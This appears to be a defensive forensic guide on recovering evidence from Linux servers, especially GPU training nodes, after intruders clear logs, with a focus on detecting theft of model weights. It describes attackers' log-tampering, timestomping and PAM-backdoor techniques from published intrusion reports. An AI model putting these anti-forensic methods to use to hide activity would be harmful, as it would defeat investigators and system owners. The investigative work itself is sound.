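# Forensic traces on Linux servers that survive cleared logs

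## What a Linux server records, and what clearing its logs removes

To work out what happened on a Linux server, most people start with the text logs, which are plain files under `/var/log` where a background program called the syslog daemon writes a line for each event. An intruder with root access, which means full administrative control, can empty those files in a second. Other records of the same events are stored elsewhere on the machine in other formats. They include the systemd journal, a binary log database written by the service systemd-journald; audit records from the Linux kernel's audit subsystem; login databases; the shell's command history; the file system's own bookkeeping; and the state of any containers. Emptying the text logs changes the file system's bookkeeping but leaves the others intact. Each emptied file gets a new size and new timestamps and gives up its disk blocks,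 and these changes can themselves be evidence.

An investigator may find cleared logs on any Linux server. On a GPU node, a server in a cluster that trains AI models, the investigator often needs to find out whether someone copied a model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the files can run the model with suitable hardware and software.

### The records of one login

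Suppose someone connects to the account `alice` from the address 203.0.113.7 at 02:14, copies one file and disconnects. The connection uses SSH, the standard protocol for working on a remote machine, and the server handles it with a program called sshd.

sshd hands part of the job to PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), a framework that lets programs share one set of login rules. As the security company AhnLab describes the sequence, sshd calls the function `pam_authenticate()` in the library libpam. The library loads the modules that the configuration lists, runs each one's `pam_sm_authenticate()` function and combines the results. That is the path for a password. If alice's visitor has a cryptographic key instead, sshd checks the key itself and uses PAM only to check the account and open the session. Either way two messages result: one from sshd with the account, address, port and method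 (for a key, also its fingerprint), and one from PAM about the new session.

On a modern system both messages go first to systemd-journald, which adds details from the kernel rather than the sender, such as the process ID and the program's path, and stores the entry. The syslog daemon, usually rsyslog, then gets a copy. On Ubuntu, systemd-journald forwards each message to rsyslog, which writes it to `/var/log/auth.log`. On the Red Hat family, rsyslog reads the messages from the systemd journal and writes them to `/var/log/secure`.

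So for these messages the text log is a second copy, and clearing it does nothing to the first. There are exceptions, and an investigator should check for them early:

- Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and 9 by default keep the systemd journal only in memory, so there the text log is the only copy on disk.
- The two copies cover different periods. systemd-journald discards old entries when it reaches a size limit, while the text logs typically go back about four weeks, so either may reach further back.
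- Some programs write their own files and bypass both. Nikkel (2023), in *Forensic Artifacts in Modern Linux Systems*, lists these as one of the three usual destinations of log messages, next to syslog and the systemd journal.

Nikkel also warns that files in `/var/log` "are disappearing from use", and some current distributions no longer install a syslog daemon. On those systems, an empty or missing `auth.log` is not evidence of an intruder.

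The kernel's audit subsystem also records the login. sshd and PAM submit events for the authentication and the session. The kernel adds its own event when PAM sets the login user ID, a number that stays with alice's later processes even if she switches to root. The auditd daemon writes these events to `/var/log/audit/audit.log`. Red Hat systems normally come with auditd installed, but on Ubuntu the administrator has to install it.

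The login databases are small binary files with one record per event. According to Sandfly Security's *Using Linux utmpdump for Forensics and Detecting Log File Tampering* (2019), `utmp` lists the users logged in now, `wtmp` lists current and past logins as well as reboots, and `btmp` lists failed attempts. `lastlog` holds the latest login of each account. Newer distributions are replacing several of these files with SQLite databases. sshd adds a `wtmp` entry only for a session with a terminal, so a visitor who only fetches a file with scp may not appear in `wtmp`, even if they haven't edited anything.

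### The records of one copied file

Suppose the person logged in as alice now copies a file from shared storage to a local drive. By default, Linux keeps detailed records of logins but logs almost nothing about which files users read.

The shell, usually bash, keeps typed commands in memory and writes them to `~/.bash_history` when the session ends. It does not save commands that the visitor passes directly to SSH from outside. The audit system records the copy only if an administrator wrote a rule that covers the program or the path. By default, sshd does not log the names of files that a client downloads. No standard log on the node records how many bytes leave it.

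The file system records metadata without any configuration. The new file gets a size, an owner and a set of times, and its directory gets a new modification time. On ext4 and XFS, these metadata changes go first to the file-system journal, which is used for crash recovery and is unrelated to the systemd journal. The original file may also get a new access time, but this evidence is patchy. Under the usual mount option, `relatime`, the kernel updates the access time only if the old one is more than a day old or no later than the file's last change, and administrators of large storage systems often switch access times off.

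If the file was copied inside a container, the copy is stored in the container's writable layer, a directory on the host. The container runtime, the software that starts and tracks containers, manages that directory alongside its own state.

| Record | Usual place | Trace of the login | Trace of the copied file |
|---|---|---|---|
| systemd journal | `/var/log/journal`, or `/run/log/journal` in memory | Account, address, port, key fingerprint, session start and end | None, unless a program such as sudo logs the command |
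| Text logs | `auth.log` and `syslog` (Ubuntu); `secure` and `messages` (Red Hat) | The same messages, with fewer details | As above |
| Audit records | `/var/log/audit/audit.log` | Authentication, session, login user ID | Program and path, if a rule covers them |
| Login databases | `/run/utmp`; `wtmp`, `btmp` and `lastlog` in `/var/log` | Account, terminal, address, times | None |
| Shell history | `~/.bash_history` | None | The typed command, often without a time |
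| File metadata | Every file system, and its file-system journal | New times on the log files | Name, size, owner, times |
| Container state | `/var/lib/containerd`, `/var/lib/docker`, `/var/log/pods` | None for a login to the host | New file in the writable layer |

### What a log file is on disk

To predict what survives when someone clears a log, it helps to separate four things that a directory listing shows as one.

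The *directory entry* for `auth.log` in `/var/log` holds little more than the file's name and the number of its *inode*. The inode is the on-disk record of the file's owner, permissions, size, times and data location, but not its name. The log's text sits in disk blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, which the inode lists as *extents*. An extent is a run of consecutive blocks, recorded as a starting point and a length. A log of 10 MiB takes 2,560 blocks. Because logs grow slowly while other files grow around them, those blocks often lie in several extents far apart.

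Disk blocks that belong to no current file are called *unallocated space*. When a file is deleted or truncated, the file system marks the freed blocks as available but leaves the old text in them until another file overwrites it. An investigator can search for this text by its structure, a technique called carving. Log lines are easy to find this way because they start with a date and a host name. Carving may fail on a solid-state drive because the system uses the TRIM command to identify free blocks to the drive, and their old content is usually unreadable afterward.

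### Four ways to clear a log

**Deletion** removes a log's directory entry. The kernel frees the inode and its extents only when no process has the file open. On a running server, rsyslog normally keeps `auth.log` open and continues writing to the deleted file. An investigator who arrives before rsyslog restarts or rotates its logs can copy the entire file, including lines written after the deletion, through `/proc`, which lists every process's open files. After that, the text is in unallocated space. ext4 wipes the list of extents from the deleted inode, while XFS leaves much of it in place, so recovery differs between the two file systems.

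**Cutting the file to zero length** keeps the name and the inode but frees the disk blocks, leaving the old text in unallocated space. rsyslog keeps writing to the same file, so the first line is now later than the inode's birth time. Normal weekly rotation renames the old log and starts a new one, so on a busy server the two times agree to within minutes. If the inode dates from Sunday and the first line from Wednesday at 03:12, someone or something emptied the file on Wednesday. It may have been the rotation program, which has an option to copy a log and then empty the original. The investigator therefore has to read its configuration before drawing a conclusion.

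**Editing** a log usually replaces it, because most editors write a new file and give it the old name. The complete earlier version becomes a deleted file, and the new log contains lines older than its own inode. Restoring a backup produces the same mismatch. rsyslog also still has the old inode open, so the visible `auth.log` stops growing. If a tool rewrites the existing file instead, the new text may overwrite the old blocks, and only blocks beyond the new end keep their former content. The modification time of `wtmp` should match its last record. A later time points to a rewrite, but this check works only until the next login updates the file.

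**Overwriting** a log replaces the text in its own blocks before any deletion. On ext4 and XFS, the old text is then practically unrecoverable, and the file-system journal can't restore it because in its normal mode it contains only metadata. Btrfs and ZFS normally write new data to new blocks, so overwriting there can leave the old version in unallocated space.

None of the four affects copies the intruder overlooked. Rotation leaves older logs beside the current one under names like `auth.log.1` and `auth.log.2.gz`. The compressed ones also survive in unallocated space after deletion, but a plain-text search will miss them. The systemd journal and `audit.log` are also files, so everything above applies if the intruder targets them too.

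### Intrusions in which someone cleared the logs

MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives an idea of which logs intruders usually target. It lists text logs (general, authentication, kernel, cron, mail and web server) and the login databases `utmp` and `wtmp`. It also names two groups, Rocke and TeamTNT, that removed such files. More recent cases show a wider range of methods and the evidence investigators still found.

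Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, published an account in 2025 of Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into several large US telecommunications companies. The intruders routinely cleared `.bash_history`, `auth.log`, `lastlog`, `wtmp` and `btmp`. That covers shell history, the authentication log and three login databases, which is fairly thorough. Talos nevertheless reported:

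- new accounts in `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/shadow`
- added SSH keys
- extra SSH servers on high ports, one of them on port 57722
- changed device configurations
- a custom packet-capture program, JumbledPath, which itself tried to clear logs on the machines it passed through

Most of these had to stay in place for the intruders to keep their access, which in one case lasted over three years. The devices were switches and routers with a Linux layer, not ordinary servers, so the case gives little evidence of whether a systemd journal or audit records would have survived. Talos advises defenders to look for a gap or a drop in normal logging, a check that works on any system.

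*The Covert Operator's Playbook*, a 2025 report by Unit 42 of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more careful intruders, who attacked telecommunications operators in Southwest Asia between February and November 2024. They converted `wtmp` to text and removed only the lines with their own address, rather than emptying the file. They also kept their sessions out of `.bash_history`, deleted programs after use and gave their files the timestamps of legitimate ones.

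Unit 42 still recovered a range of backdoors and concluded that the group had probably got in by guessing SSH passwords. One backdoor replaced `pam_unix.so`, the PAM module that checks passwords, and saved captured passwords in a hidden file, `/usr/bin/.dbus.log`. It updated that file by writing a new one and renaming it, so the inode's birth time should show when it last captured a new password. The inode can also hold evidence of the false timestamps. The ordinary tool for setting a file's times changes the access and modification times, but the kernel sets the inode's change time to the moment of the tampering and leaves the birth time unchanged.

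Unit 42 found "no clear evidence of data collection or exfiltration" and noted how well the group covered its tracks. This is an uncomfortable result for someone investigating a theft of weights, because the investigators could show that the group was there, and roughly how, but not what, if anything, it took.

In May 2026 the security company Group-IB identified a cryptocurrency-mining campaign whose operators disabled logging services and removed authentication logs. Mascellino (2026), in *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts*, reports that the operators became root and then used a PAM rule that lets root take on other accounts without a password. They spread scheduled jobs across unmonitored accounts, and the miner deleted its own program file once it was running. Little evidence remained on disk of how they had become root, but the scheduled jobs, a lock file at `/tmp/.lock`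 and the miner in memory were still there. The kernel keeps the inode of a deleted program while it is running, so an investigator can copy the file through `/proc` until the process ends. The same is true of a deleted log that rsyslog still has open. If the operators stop only rsyslog, systemd records this in its journal.

Some malware also has log wiping built in. QLNX, a remote-control program for Linux that Trend Micro analysed, wipes system logs, runs from memory and hides its processes, files and network ports. The output of ordinary commands may therefore be unreliable on a machine with a program like this installed.

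None of these accounts describes a GPU cluster. Two reports of attacks on AI infrastructure help show which records to expect, though neither mentions cleared logs. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes intruders who got in through an exposed job agent of Ray, a system that distributes computing jobs across a cluster. That route involves no SSH login, so even complete `auth.log` and `wtmp` files could show no trace of the entry. The intruders also altered the NVIDIA library that reports GPU activity, so the node's own readings of its GPU load are unreliable.

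The other report, Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, describes unauthorized activity that spanned 16 days and keys that gave access to customers' virtual machines. A login with a stolen key produces a normal log entry, with the right account and key fingerprint. Only the source address, the time and the activity after the login can reveal that the key was stolen.

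### The layout of a GPU node

A GPU node is mostly an ordinary Linux server, typically running Ubuntu or a member of the Red Hat family such as Rocky Linux. A common design has eight accelerators and two sets of local NVMe drives, which are fast solid-state drives. NVIDIA's DGX H100, for instance, has two 1.92-terabyte drives for the operating system and eight 3.84-terabyte drives for data. The logs are on the operating system drives. The data drives are scratch space, where jobs keep temporary copies of training data. Checkpoints, the saved states of a model in training, normally go to network storage shared by all the nodes. Files deleted from that storage are not in the node's unallocated space, and any access logs are kept by the storage system.

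Users usually submit work to a scheduler instead of starting it on a node directly. The scheduler is most often Slurm, which comes from scientific computing, or Kubernetes, which runs everything in containers. On the node, Slurm's daemon often writes its own log file, and the Kubernetes agent, kubelet, usually logs to the systemd journal. On other machines, Slurm can store its job history in a central database, and the Kubernetes control server can log each request, including requests to open a shell in a container. An intruder with root on one node does not automatically have access to the records on those other machines.

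Some clusters have nodes with no system drive. Each node loads a standard image over the network when it starts and keeps its root file system in memory. `/var/log`, the systemd journal, the login databases and root's shell history are therefore also in memory, and are lost when the node restarts. Investigators have no system drive from which to recover deleted logs, so they can examine only the node's memory while it is running, the scratch drives, and whatever the node sent elsewhere.

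A thief of model weights would touch most of these parts. They need a way in, which may be an SSH login, a scheduler job or a shell in a container, and an account that can read the checkpoint directory. Reading the files may leave only an access time or an entry in the storage system's logs. A model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes, and sending that over a 10-gigabit connection takes about eleven minutes at full speed. If the thief first gathers or compresses the files on a scratch drive, this creates new inodes for conspicuously large files, and deleting those files afterwards frees hundreds of gigabytes of blocks at once. If they stream the files straight from shared storage to the outside, the scratch drives hold no trace of the copy. The best evidence may then be the network equipment's traffic records and whatever the transfer program left behind,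 such as a configuration file, a line of shell history or a process that is still running.

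## Preserving a GPU node before the evidence decays

A transfer program still running on a GPU node may be the best evidence of a theft, and a reboot destroys it. But operators and repair scripts routinely reboot misbehaving nodes, and many clusters then reinstall them from a standard image. The investigator's first job is therefore to stop people and software from rebooting or reinstalling the node.

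The order of collection goes from the evidence that disappears fastest to the evidence that lasts longest:

1. Isolate the node from the network and the scheduler, with the power on.
2. Capture its memory.
3. Copy the files that exist only while it runs.
4. Image the drives, which means copying every block, including unallocated space.

| Source | With time | After a reboot | After reinstallation |
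|---|---|---|---|
| Processes, network connections | Change constantly | Gone | Gone |
| Kernel message buffer | New messages overwrite the oldest | Gone, except for copies in logs | Gone |
| systemd journal in `/run` | Oldest entries go at a size limit | Gone | Gone |
| Deleted file that a process holds open | Goes when the process closes it | At best, old text in unallocated space | Gone |
| Cached file pages | Kernel reuses the memory | Gone | Gone |
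| Logs on the system drive | Rotation deletes the oldest | Survive | Usually gone |
| Unallocated space | New files overwrite it, TRIM empties it | Mostly survives, but startup writes new data | Usually gone on a solid-state drive |
| File-system journal | New changes overwrite old ones | Survives in part | Gone |
| Scratch drives | Clean-up scripts delete files | Survive, unless the cluster reformats them | Usually gone |

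Reinstallation does more damage on a solid-state drive than on a hard disk. The standard commands that create an ext4 or XFS file system first send TRIM for the whole volume, so even blocks that the new system never overwrites lose their old content. Some cluster managers only synchronise the existing root file system with the image, which can delete programs the intruder added but leave `/var/log` in place.

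### Isolating the node

The scheduler has to stop sending work to the node without ending the work already there. In Slurm, the state DRAIN does this, whereas DOWN kills the running jobs. In Kubernetes, the command is `kubectl cordon`. Unlike Slurm's DRAIN, `kubectl drain` also evicts the node's containers, which deletes their writable layers. The operator should switch off automatic repair and network booting for the node at the same time.

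Before cutting the network, the investigator should take a few seconds to save the list of open connections (`ss -tanp`) and compare the node's clock with a trusted one. If data is visibly leaving the node, the investigator should cut the network first. The block should be at the switch or cloud firewall, because an intruder with root can undo one on the node itself. A GPU node usually has separate networks for storage, traffic between GPUs and remote management, and the investigator should account for all of them while leaving one path open to a collection server.

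By default, Slurm marks a node as down after it has been unresponsive for five minutes, and Kubernetes starts evicting its containers after about the same time. Commands to stop its jobs and containers can't reach the node while it is isolated, but they arrive as soon as someone reconnects it, so it should stay isolated until collection is complete.

The investigator also needs to stop two scheduled tasks early: `fstrim.timer`, which sends TRIM, and log rotation, which makes rsyslog close any deleted log it still has open. Stopping them changes the system slightly and adds entries to the systemd journal, so they write down the time and the command.

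### Stopping the training job or leaving it running

Leaving a job running can destroy evidence, because each checkpoint it writes to a scratch drive may overwrite deleted files, and each batch of training data pushes older pages out of memory. If the thief is working through the job, it may also still be copying weights. But killing the job can destroy evidence too, because its processes close their files and release their memory, and many clusters run a script after each job that empties its temporary directories.

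Pausing the job is usually the best compromise. Sending SIGSTOP to its processes, or suspending them as a group with the kernel's freezer, halts them and keeps their memory and open files in place. If the investigator does this just before cutting the network, the local processes don't crash when their connections fail.

The job's processes on other nodes will still time out, so the operator loses the work since the last checkpoint but can restart the job without the isolated node. On 1,024 GPUs at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, repeating one hour of work costs about $2,000. That is a small cost if someone may have taken the model, so there is little reason to leave the job running.

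### Capturing memory

Three free tools can copy the memory of a running Linux machine. LiME is a kernel module that has to be compiled for the node's exact kernel. AVML, from Microsoft, is an ordinary program that reads memory through special files such as `/proc/kcore`. The newest, introduced by Oliveri, Cavenati and colleagues in *LEMON* (2026), uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small, checked programs inside the kernel.

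Which memory-capture tool works depends largely on Secure Boot, a firmware feature that lets only signed software start. When it is active, the major distributions put the kernel into a state called lockdown. In its usual "integrity" mode, the kernel refuses unsigned modules, including LiME, and adding a new signing key requires a reboot. If the cluster operator has already enrolled a key for the NVIDIA driver, that key can also sign LiME.

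It is less clear whether AVML works under lockdown. According to its documentation and the comparison by Oliveri and colleagues, it can't capture memory there. Yet Oliveri and colleagues also write that only the stricter "confidentiality" mode removes `/proc/kcore`, and no major distribution turns that mode on by default. Trying AVML takes seconds, so it seems worth doing. LEMON worked on a physical Ubuntu 24.04 machine with Secure Boot and integrity mode on, but it needs kernel 5.5 or later, and confidentiality mode can block it too.

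A cluster has many identical nodes, so the investigator can compile and test every tool on a healthy one first. *New tool* (Clausing, 2017) describes an investigation of a server that could not go offline. Clausing got a memory image, but then two standard programs for listing file times failed, and he had to write a replacement during the case.

#### How long it takes

A large GPU node has about 2 TiB of ordinary memory. Capturing it at 2 GB/s takes a little over 18 minutes and requires a network link of at least 16 gigabits per second and a collection server that can write as fast. At 1 gigabit per second, the same capture takes almost five hours.

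In the tests by Oliveri and colleagues, all three tools used the full speed of the disk or network. But their physical machine had 32 GB of memory, about a sixty-fourth of a GPU node's, and the network ran at 1 gigabit per second. The tests therefore don't show whether one connection can sustain 2 GB/s, which is worth measuring on a healthy node.

The memory-capture tools leave out the GPUs' own memory. LEMON, for instance, copies only the regions that the kernel marks as system memory. The eight GPUs in a DGX H100 have another 640 GB, which may contain the weights of the running model. Finding the weights there is weak evidence of theft, because the job needs them.

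#### How reliable the image is

The machine keeps running during the memory capture, so the image mixes pages from different moments. Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, recorded every kernel write while they copied a virtual machine's memory. On an idle Linux system with 4 GiB, up to 14.6% of kernel pointers led to a page that had changed between when they copied the pointer and when they copied the page. A busy node with 500 times the memory will probably produce a less consistent image.

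A process or connection may therefore have existed even if it is missing from the analysis. Text is more robust because the tools generally copy at least one 4,096-byte page at a time, so a log line within a single page is normally intact.

Where the image is written matters more than which tool makes it. In the 2026 tests on a minimal 8 GB virtual machine, 2.68% of the bytes differed from a true snapshot when the tools wrote to disk, compared with under 0.2% when they sent the image over the network. Both figures were about ten times higher on a full Ubuntu desktop.

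Oliveri and Balzarotti found that saving 1 GiB of memory to disk in the normal way made the kernel write to about 249,000 different pages, nearly all the machine had, while sending it over the network made the kernel write to fewer than 500. The pages written when saving to disk include free memory, where the text of a deleted log may remain. A local image file would also overwrite unallocated space on the drive, where the investigator hopes to find the same log.

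One research team prefers LiME to AVML where both work, because the kernel makes fewer writes during the capture. On one test system, it made 5.6 billion writes with LiME and 9.7 billion with AVML. If the capture can't be sent over the network, the team recommends an external disk formatted with ext4 or XFS. FAT32, which is popular among investigators, gave the worst results.

AVML 0.20.0 can send a memory image straight to another machine, whereas earlier versions had to save it to disk before uploading it. According to AVML's documentation, the connection is unencrypted and cannot resume, so it should go through an SSH tunnel, and any interruption means starting again. LiME can also send the image over the network and calculate a hash for checking the copy. By default, it skips pages that take too long to read, but `timeout=0` turns this off.

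### Copying what exists only while the node runs

The memory image contains all the evidence in this step, but extracting a file from it is harder than copying the file from a live system. If log rotation is due within minutes and the investigator can't stop it, they should make these small copies before capturing memory.

On systems that keep the systemd journal only in memory, `/run/log/journal` holds the whole database. The investigator copies this directory as it is, because exporting the journal to text drops some of the structure that later checks need.

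The **kernel message buffer** is a fixed area of memory, often a megabyte or less, where the kernel writes messages about drivers, drives and crashes. The `dmesg` command prints it. If an intruder clears the buffer, the kernel only moves a marker so that `dmesg` skips the earlier messages. Reading `/dev/kmsg` from the start still returns them, as long as newer messages haven't overwritten them.

**Deleted files that a process holds open.** Suppose rsyslog has process number 812 and still writes to the log that someone deleted. The investigator copies that log through `/proc` in three steps:

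1. `ls -l /proc/[0-9]*/fd` lists the open files of all processes. One line shows descriptor 7 of process 812 pointing to `/var/log/auth.log (deleted)`.
2. `stat -L /proc/812/fd/7` prints the inode number, size and times, which the investigator saves before touching the content.
3. `cp /proc/812/fd/7 /mnt/collect/auth.log.deleted` copies the content to storage outside the node.

The copy opens the file separately for reading, so rsyslog's position in it doesn't change. This is safe only for regular files, because reading from a pipe takes the data away from the program waiting for it. The link `/proc/812/exe` leads to the program file in the same way, even after the file is deleted, and `/proc/812/map_files` covers files that a process has mapped into memory and then closed. A log that someone cut to zero length can't be recovered this way, because the open file is the emptied one.

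Malware such as QLNX can hide its processes from these listings, so the investigator should repeat the search in the memory image, which may contain processes the live listing omitted.

The Linux page cache keeps recently used file content in spare memory. Trail of Bits' *mquire* (2026) describes a free tool that reads this cache from a memory image. The tool can print deleted system logs if they are still cached, and can export other cached files.

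The kernel drops a deleted file's pages from the cache when the last process closes the file, and drops a truncated file's pages immediately. The text stays in free memory until the kernel reuses that memory, and only a raw search of the memory image will find it.

mquire takes the layout of the kernel's data from the image itself, which requires kernel 6.4 or later. The standard kernels of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and Ubuntu 22.04 are older. For those the usual tool is Volatility, which needs a matching description of the kernel, and a healthy node with the same kernel helps the investigator build one. Volatility can also find typed bash commands in a process's memory.

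In a theft case, cached pages of checkpoint files show that the node read those files recently, even if the storage doesn't record access times. Normal jobs read checkpoints too, so this evidence is useful mainly on a node whose jobs had no need for that model. Programs that bypass the cache leave no such pages.

### Collection programs

UAC (Unix-like Artifacts Collector) is a shell script that gathers process details, logs and file times in order of volatility. UAC's *Welcome to the Unix-like Artifacts Collector documentation* recommends running it from an external device or a network share, but several of its examples write the results to `/tmp`, which on many servers is on the system drive. Copying those commands may overwrite deleted logs. UAC can also use trusted copies of programs like `ss` in case an intruder has replaced the node's own, but this won't help if the kernel itself returns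 false data.

Velociraptor runs as an agent on many machines and answers queries from a central server, so it is useful for finding other nodes that have the same suspicious file. It now limits its own memory use during large collections (Velociraptor, 2026). It can also examine a mounted disk image as if it were a live machine, but processes, connections and memory are then missing (Airbus Protect, 2026).

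Both programs read data that an intruder may have written, and both have had flaws that let such data attack the investigator:

- Before version 3.3.0, UAC inserted user names and home directories from `/etc/passwd` into commands without making them safe. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41451* (2026), a crafted entry could run any command on the analyst's machine.
- Velociraptor's *CVE-2026-8795 YAML Injection Leading to Potential Analyst Targeting* describes a similar risk before version 0.76.6, for analysts who work directly on collected files in a particular way. Velociraptor released version 0.77.3, which fixes several further flaws, on October 5, 2026.

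A review of an old investigation should check which versions the team used. It should also check where they wrote the output.

### How TRIM removes deleted files

Linux can send TRIM in two ways. With *continuous discard*, the file system reports blocks to the drive soon after freeing them, so a deleted log may be unreadable within seconds. With *periodic discard*, the `fstrim` program reports all free blocks at once, usually weekly. *The SGI XFS Filesystem*, the kernel's guide to XFS, recommends `fstrim` because continuous discard slows the system severely.

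Ubuntu runs `fstrim` weekly by default, around midnight at the start of Monday. If an intruder deletes `auth.log` on Wednesday at 03:12, the investigator has just under five days before the next run. A reboot can shorten this, because the timer makes up a missed run when the system starts.

Three commands show what a node does:

- `findmnt -o TARGET,FSTYPE,OPTIONS` lists the mount options. The word `discard` means continuous.
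- `systemctl list-timers --all fstrim.timer` gives the last and next periodic run.
- `lsblk --discard` shows whether each device accepts TRIM. Zeros in the columns for granularity and maximum size mean that it doesn't, which is common with an encryption layer in between.

If continuous discard is on, remounting the file system with `nodiscard` stops further losses.

After TRIM, most modern drives return zeros for the trimmed blocks, though the standards allow other results, including the old data. For NVMe drives, the `dlfeat` field in the output of `nvme id-ns` shows the drive's specified behavior. The flash chips may keep the old data for a while even when the controller returns zeros. Recovering it then requires reading the chips directly, which is specialist work and often fails because many drives encrypt what they store. `fstrim` can skip very short free ranges, so a few fragments of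 a log sometimes survive.

### Powering off and imaging the drives

Once live collection is complete, the investigator can shut the node down in order, cut its power, or image the drives while it runs.

An orderly shutdown is usually the worst option because processes close their deleted files, scripts empty temporary directories, and the file systems write out pending changes. Cutting the power avoids this. It loses roughly the last half minute of writes, which were still in memory, but otherwise leaves the drives as they were. A deleted log that rsyslog still had open keeps its inode and extents on disk, because the kernel never finished the deletion.

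Cutting the power before live collection makes sense only when a program is overwriting the drives and the investigator can't stop it.

A power cut can make an encrypted drive permanently unreadable. `lsblk` shows a software encryption layer as type `crypt`. While the node runs, the investigator can image the decrypted device above that layer, and the memory image normally contains the key. Self-encrypting drives may lock when they lose power, and `lsblk` doesn't show that they are encrypted. Unless someone has tested the recovery key, the investigator should image the drives before powering off the node.

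Cloud instances also need imaging while they run. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the contents of an instance's local drives survive a reboot but not a stop. The investigator copies those drives over the network and takes snapshots of the network volumes through the provider. Those snapshots don't rely on the compromised system. Someone must also remove the instance from any group that automatically replaces unhealthy members.

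A live disk image, like a memory image, records different parts of the data at different moments. For an unencrypted physical node, it is therefore better to image the drives after cutting the power, either from another machine or by booting the node into an external system that doesn't mount them. Many GPU nodes try to boot from the network first, so switching one on may start a reinstallation that overwrites the evidence.

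Copying starts with the system drives. A DGX H100 has two, which normally mirror each other, so the volume is 1.92 TB and takes 16 minutes to copy at 2 GB/s. The eight data drives hold 30.7 TB, which takes more than four hours at the same speed.

### Mounting an image without changing it

After a power cut, the file-system journal contains changes that the kernel has not yet written to their final places. The next mount replays the journal by writing those changes, which may overwrite older metadata that an investigator could have used. The kernel also finishes interrupted deletions during this mount, so the deleted log that rsyslog had open loses its inode and extents.

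Mounting read-only does not prevent this. As the kernel developer Dave Chinner (2024) explains in *Re: Modification of block device by R/O mount*, the option stops users from changing files, but the file system may still write to the device. This applies to ext4, XFS and most other file systems with a journal. Chinner's remedy is to make the device itself read-only and then tell the file system to skip replay:

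- for both: `blockdev --setro /dev/sdb1`
- ext4: `mount -o ro,noload /dev/sdb1 /mnt/evidence`
- XFS: `mount -o ro,norecovery,nouuid /dev/sdb1 /mnt/evidence`

The `nouuid` mount option lets you mount a copy of an XFS volume while another volume with the same UUID is mounted. For an image file, `losetup --read-only` creates a loop device that rejects writes.

The first command is necessary even for a cleanly unmounted file system. Greenslade (2023), in *Re: RO mount of ext4 filesystem causes writes*, noticed that read-only mounts changed the modification times of his image files. The ext4 maintainer Theodore Ts'o traced this to an unnecessary write and fixed it, but older kernels may still have the fault. The write didn't occur when the device itself was read-only.

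Without journal replay, the file system may look damaged, and some files may be inaccessible. The investigator can make a second copy of the image, replay the journal there and compare the two. If a file appears only in the first copy, its deletion was probably still pending in the journal.

### Nodes without a system drive

On a node that keeps its root file system in memory, the memory capture takes the place of the system drive's image. The contents of deleted files remain only in free memory, which the kernel soon reuses. Right after the memory capture, the investigator should copy the live root file system to the collection server with `tar --one-file-system` or a similar command. Directories such as `/run` and `/tmp` need their own copies if they are separate file systems.

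One advantage of these nodes is that the operator has the exact image each one started from, so comparing hashes lists every file changed since. On a node that booted last week, the list is often short, and an added SSH key or a replaced PAM module stands out. The intruder may also have altered the stored image, so the operator should compare it with a backup.

### Hashes, notes and clocks

A hash is a short number computed from a file's content, and any change to the content gives a different number. The investigator computes a SHA-256 hash of each image as it arrives and stores the hash separately from the image. Anyone can later rehash a drive that is no longer in use and compare the result with the stored hash, although a solid-state drive's content may change if it is still processing TRIM commands. Memory and live drives never produce the same image twice, so their hashes prove only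 that nobody has altered the copy since it was made.

Hashing individual files on a live system can change their access times, so the investigator should record the file times first or hash the files in the image.

The notes should list each command with its time, its result and the person who ran it. They should also include the investigators' logins, source addresses and process IDs, because these appear in the same logs as the intruder's. UAC has fields for the case number, the examiner and notes, but it can't record commands typed before it started.

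Finally, the investigator compares the node's clock with a trusted one at the start and at the end, because an isolated node can no longer correct its time over the network. If the clock is 94 seconds fast, a login logged at 02:14:00 took place at 02:12:26. This correction holds for entries from the day of the measurement. For older entries, the investigator needs the time service's messages, which may show when the clock last jumped. The investigator also records the time zone, since text logs often use local time without stating the zone.

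## Reading and checking the systemd journal

An intruder who empties the text logs often leaves the systemd journal alone. Each journal entry has a sequence number, so an investigator can often tell whether entries are missing. The journal is best read and checked on a separate analysis machine, from the copied files or the mounted image.

### Where the files are

systemd-journald writes either to `/var/log/journal` on disk or to `/run/log/journal` in memory. In both places the files lie in a subdirectory named after the machine ID, a number that identifies the installation. According to systemd's *journald.conf(5)*, the manual page for the daemon's settings, the option `Storage=` controls the choice:

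- `persistent` uses the disk and creates the directory if necessary.
- `auto` uses the disk only if `/var/log/journal` already exists.
- `volatile` uses only memory.
- `none` stores nothing, but the daemon can still forward messages to a syslog daemon.

Debian began storing the journal on disk by default with version 244.1-2 of its systemd package (Debian, 2020). Linuxiac's *Systemd 259 Released With Major Changes Ahead of Legacy SysV Removal* reports that systemd itself made this the default in version 259. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and 9 still store the journal in memory by default.

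Even with disk storage, the daemon writes entries to memory at the start of each boot and moves them to disk once `/var` is available. It also writes to memory if the disk isn't writable. The investigator should therefore collect both directories from a running server.

The daemon keeps separate files for separate users. `system.journal` holds messages from the kernel, services and system accounts, and `user-1000.journal` holds those from the regular user with user ID 1000. In *Linux Systemd Journal in Digital Forensics*, a worked example from the security training institute MCSI, a command that the user ran through sudo appeared in the user's own file, so copying only `system.journal` would have missed it.

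journalctl, the standard program for reading the systemd journal, can miss two other sets of files. A service can have its own *namespace*, with a separate daemon and a separate directory whose name ends in the namespace's name. journalctl omits these entries unless the investigator adds `--namespace=`. It also ignores any file whose name doesn't end in `.journal` or `.journal~`, so finding a renamed backup copy requires searching the image for the file signature.

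### Reading the files offline

Without further options, journalctl shows the entries of the machine it runs on, which here is the analyst's own. systemd's *journalctl(1)* lists four ways to point it elsewhere: `--directory` for a directory, `--file` for single files, `--root` for a mounted system and `--image` for a disk image. If the image is already mounted read-only and without replay of the file-system journal, `--directory` is the safest choice because journalctl then doesn't have to mount anything:

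`journalctl --directory=/mnt/evidence/var/log/journal --utc -o verbose`

`-o verbose` prints every field of every entry. A few details of journalctl can mislead an analyst:

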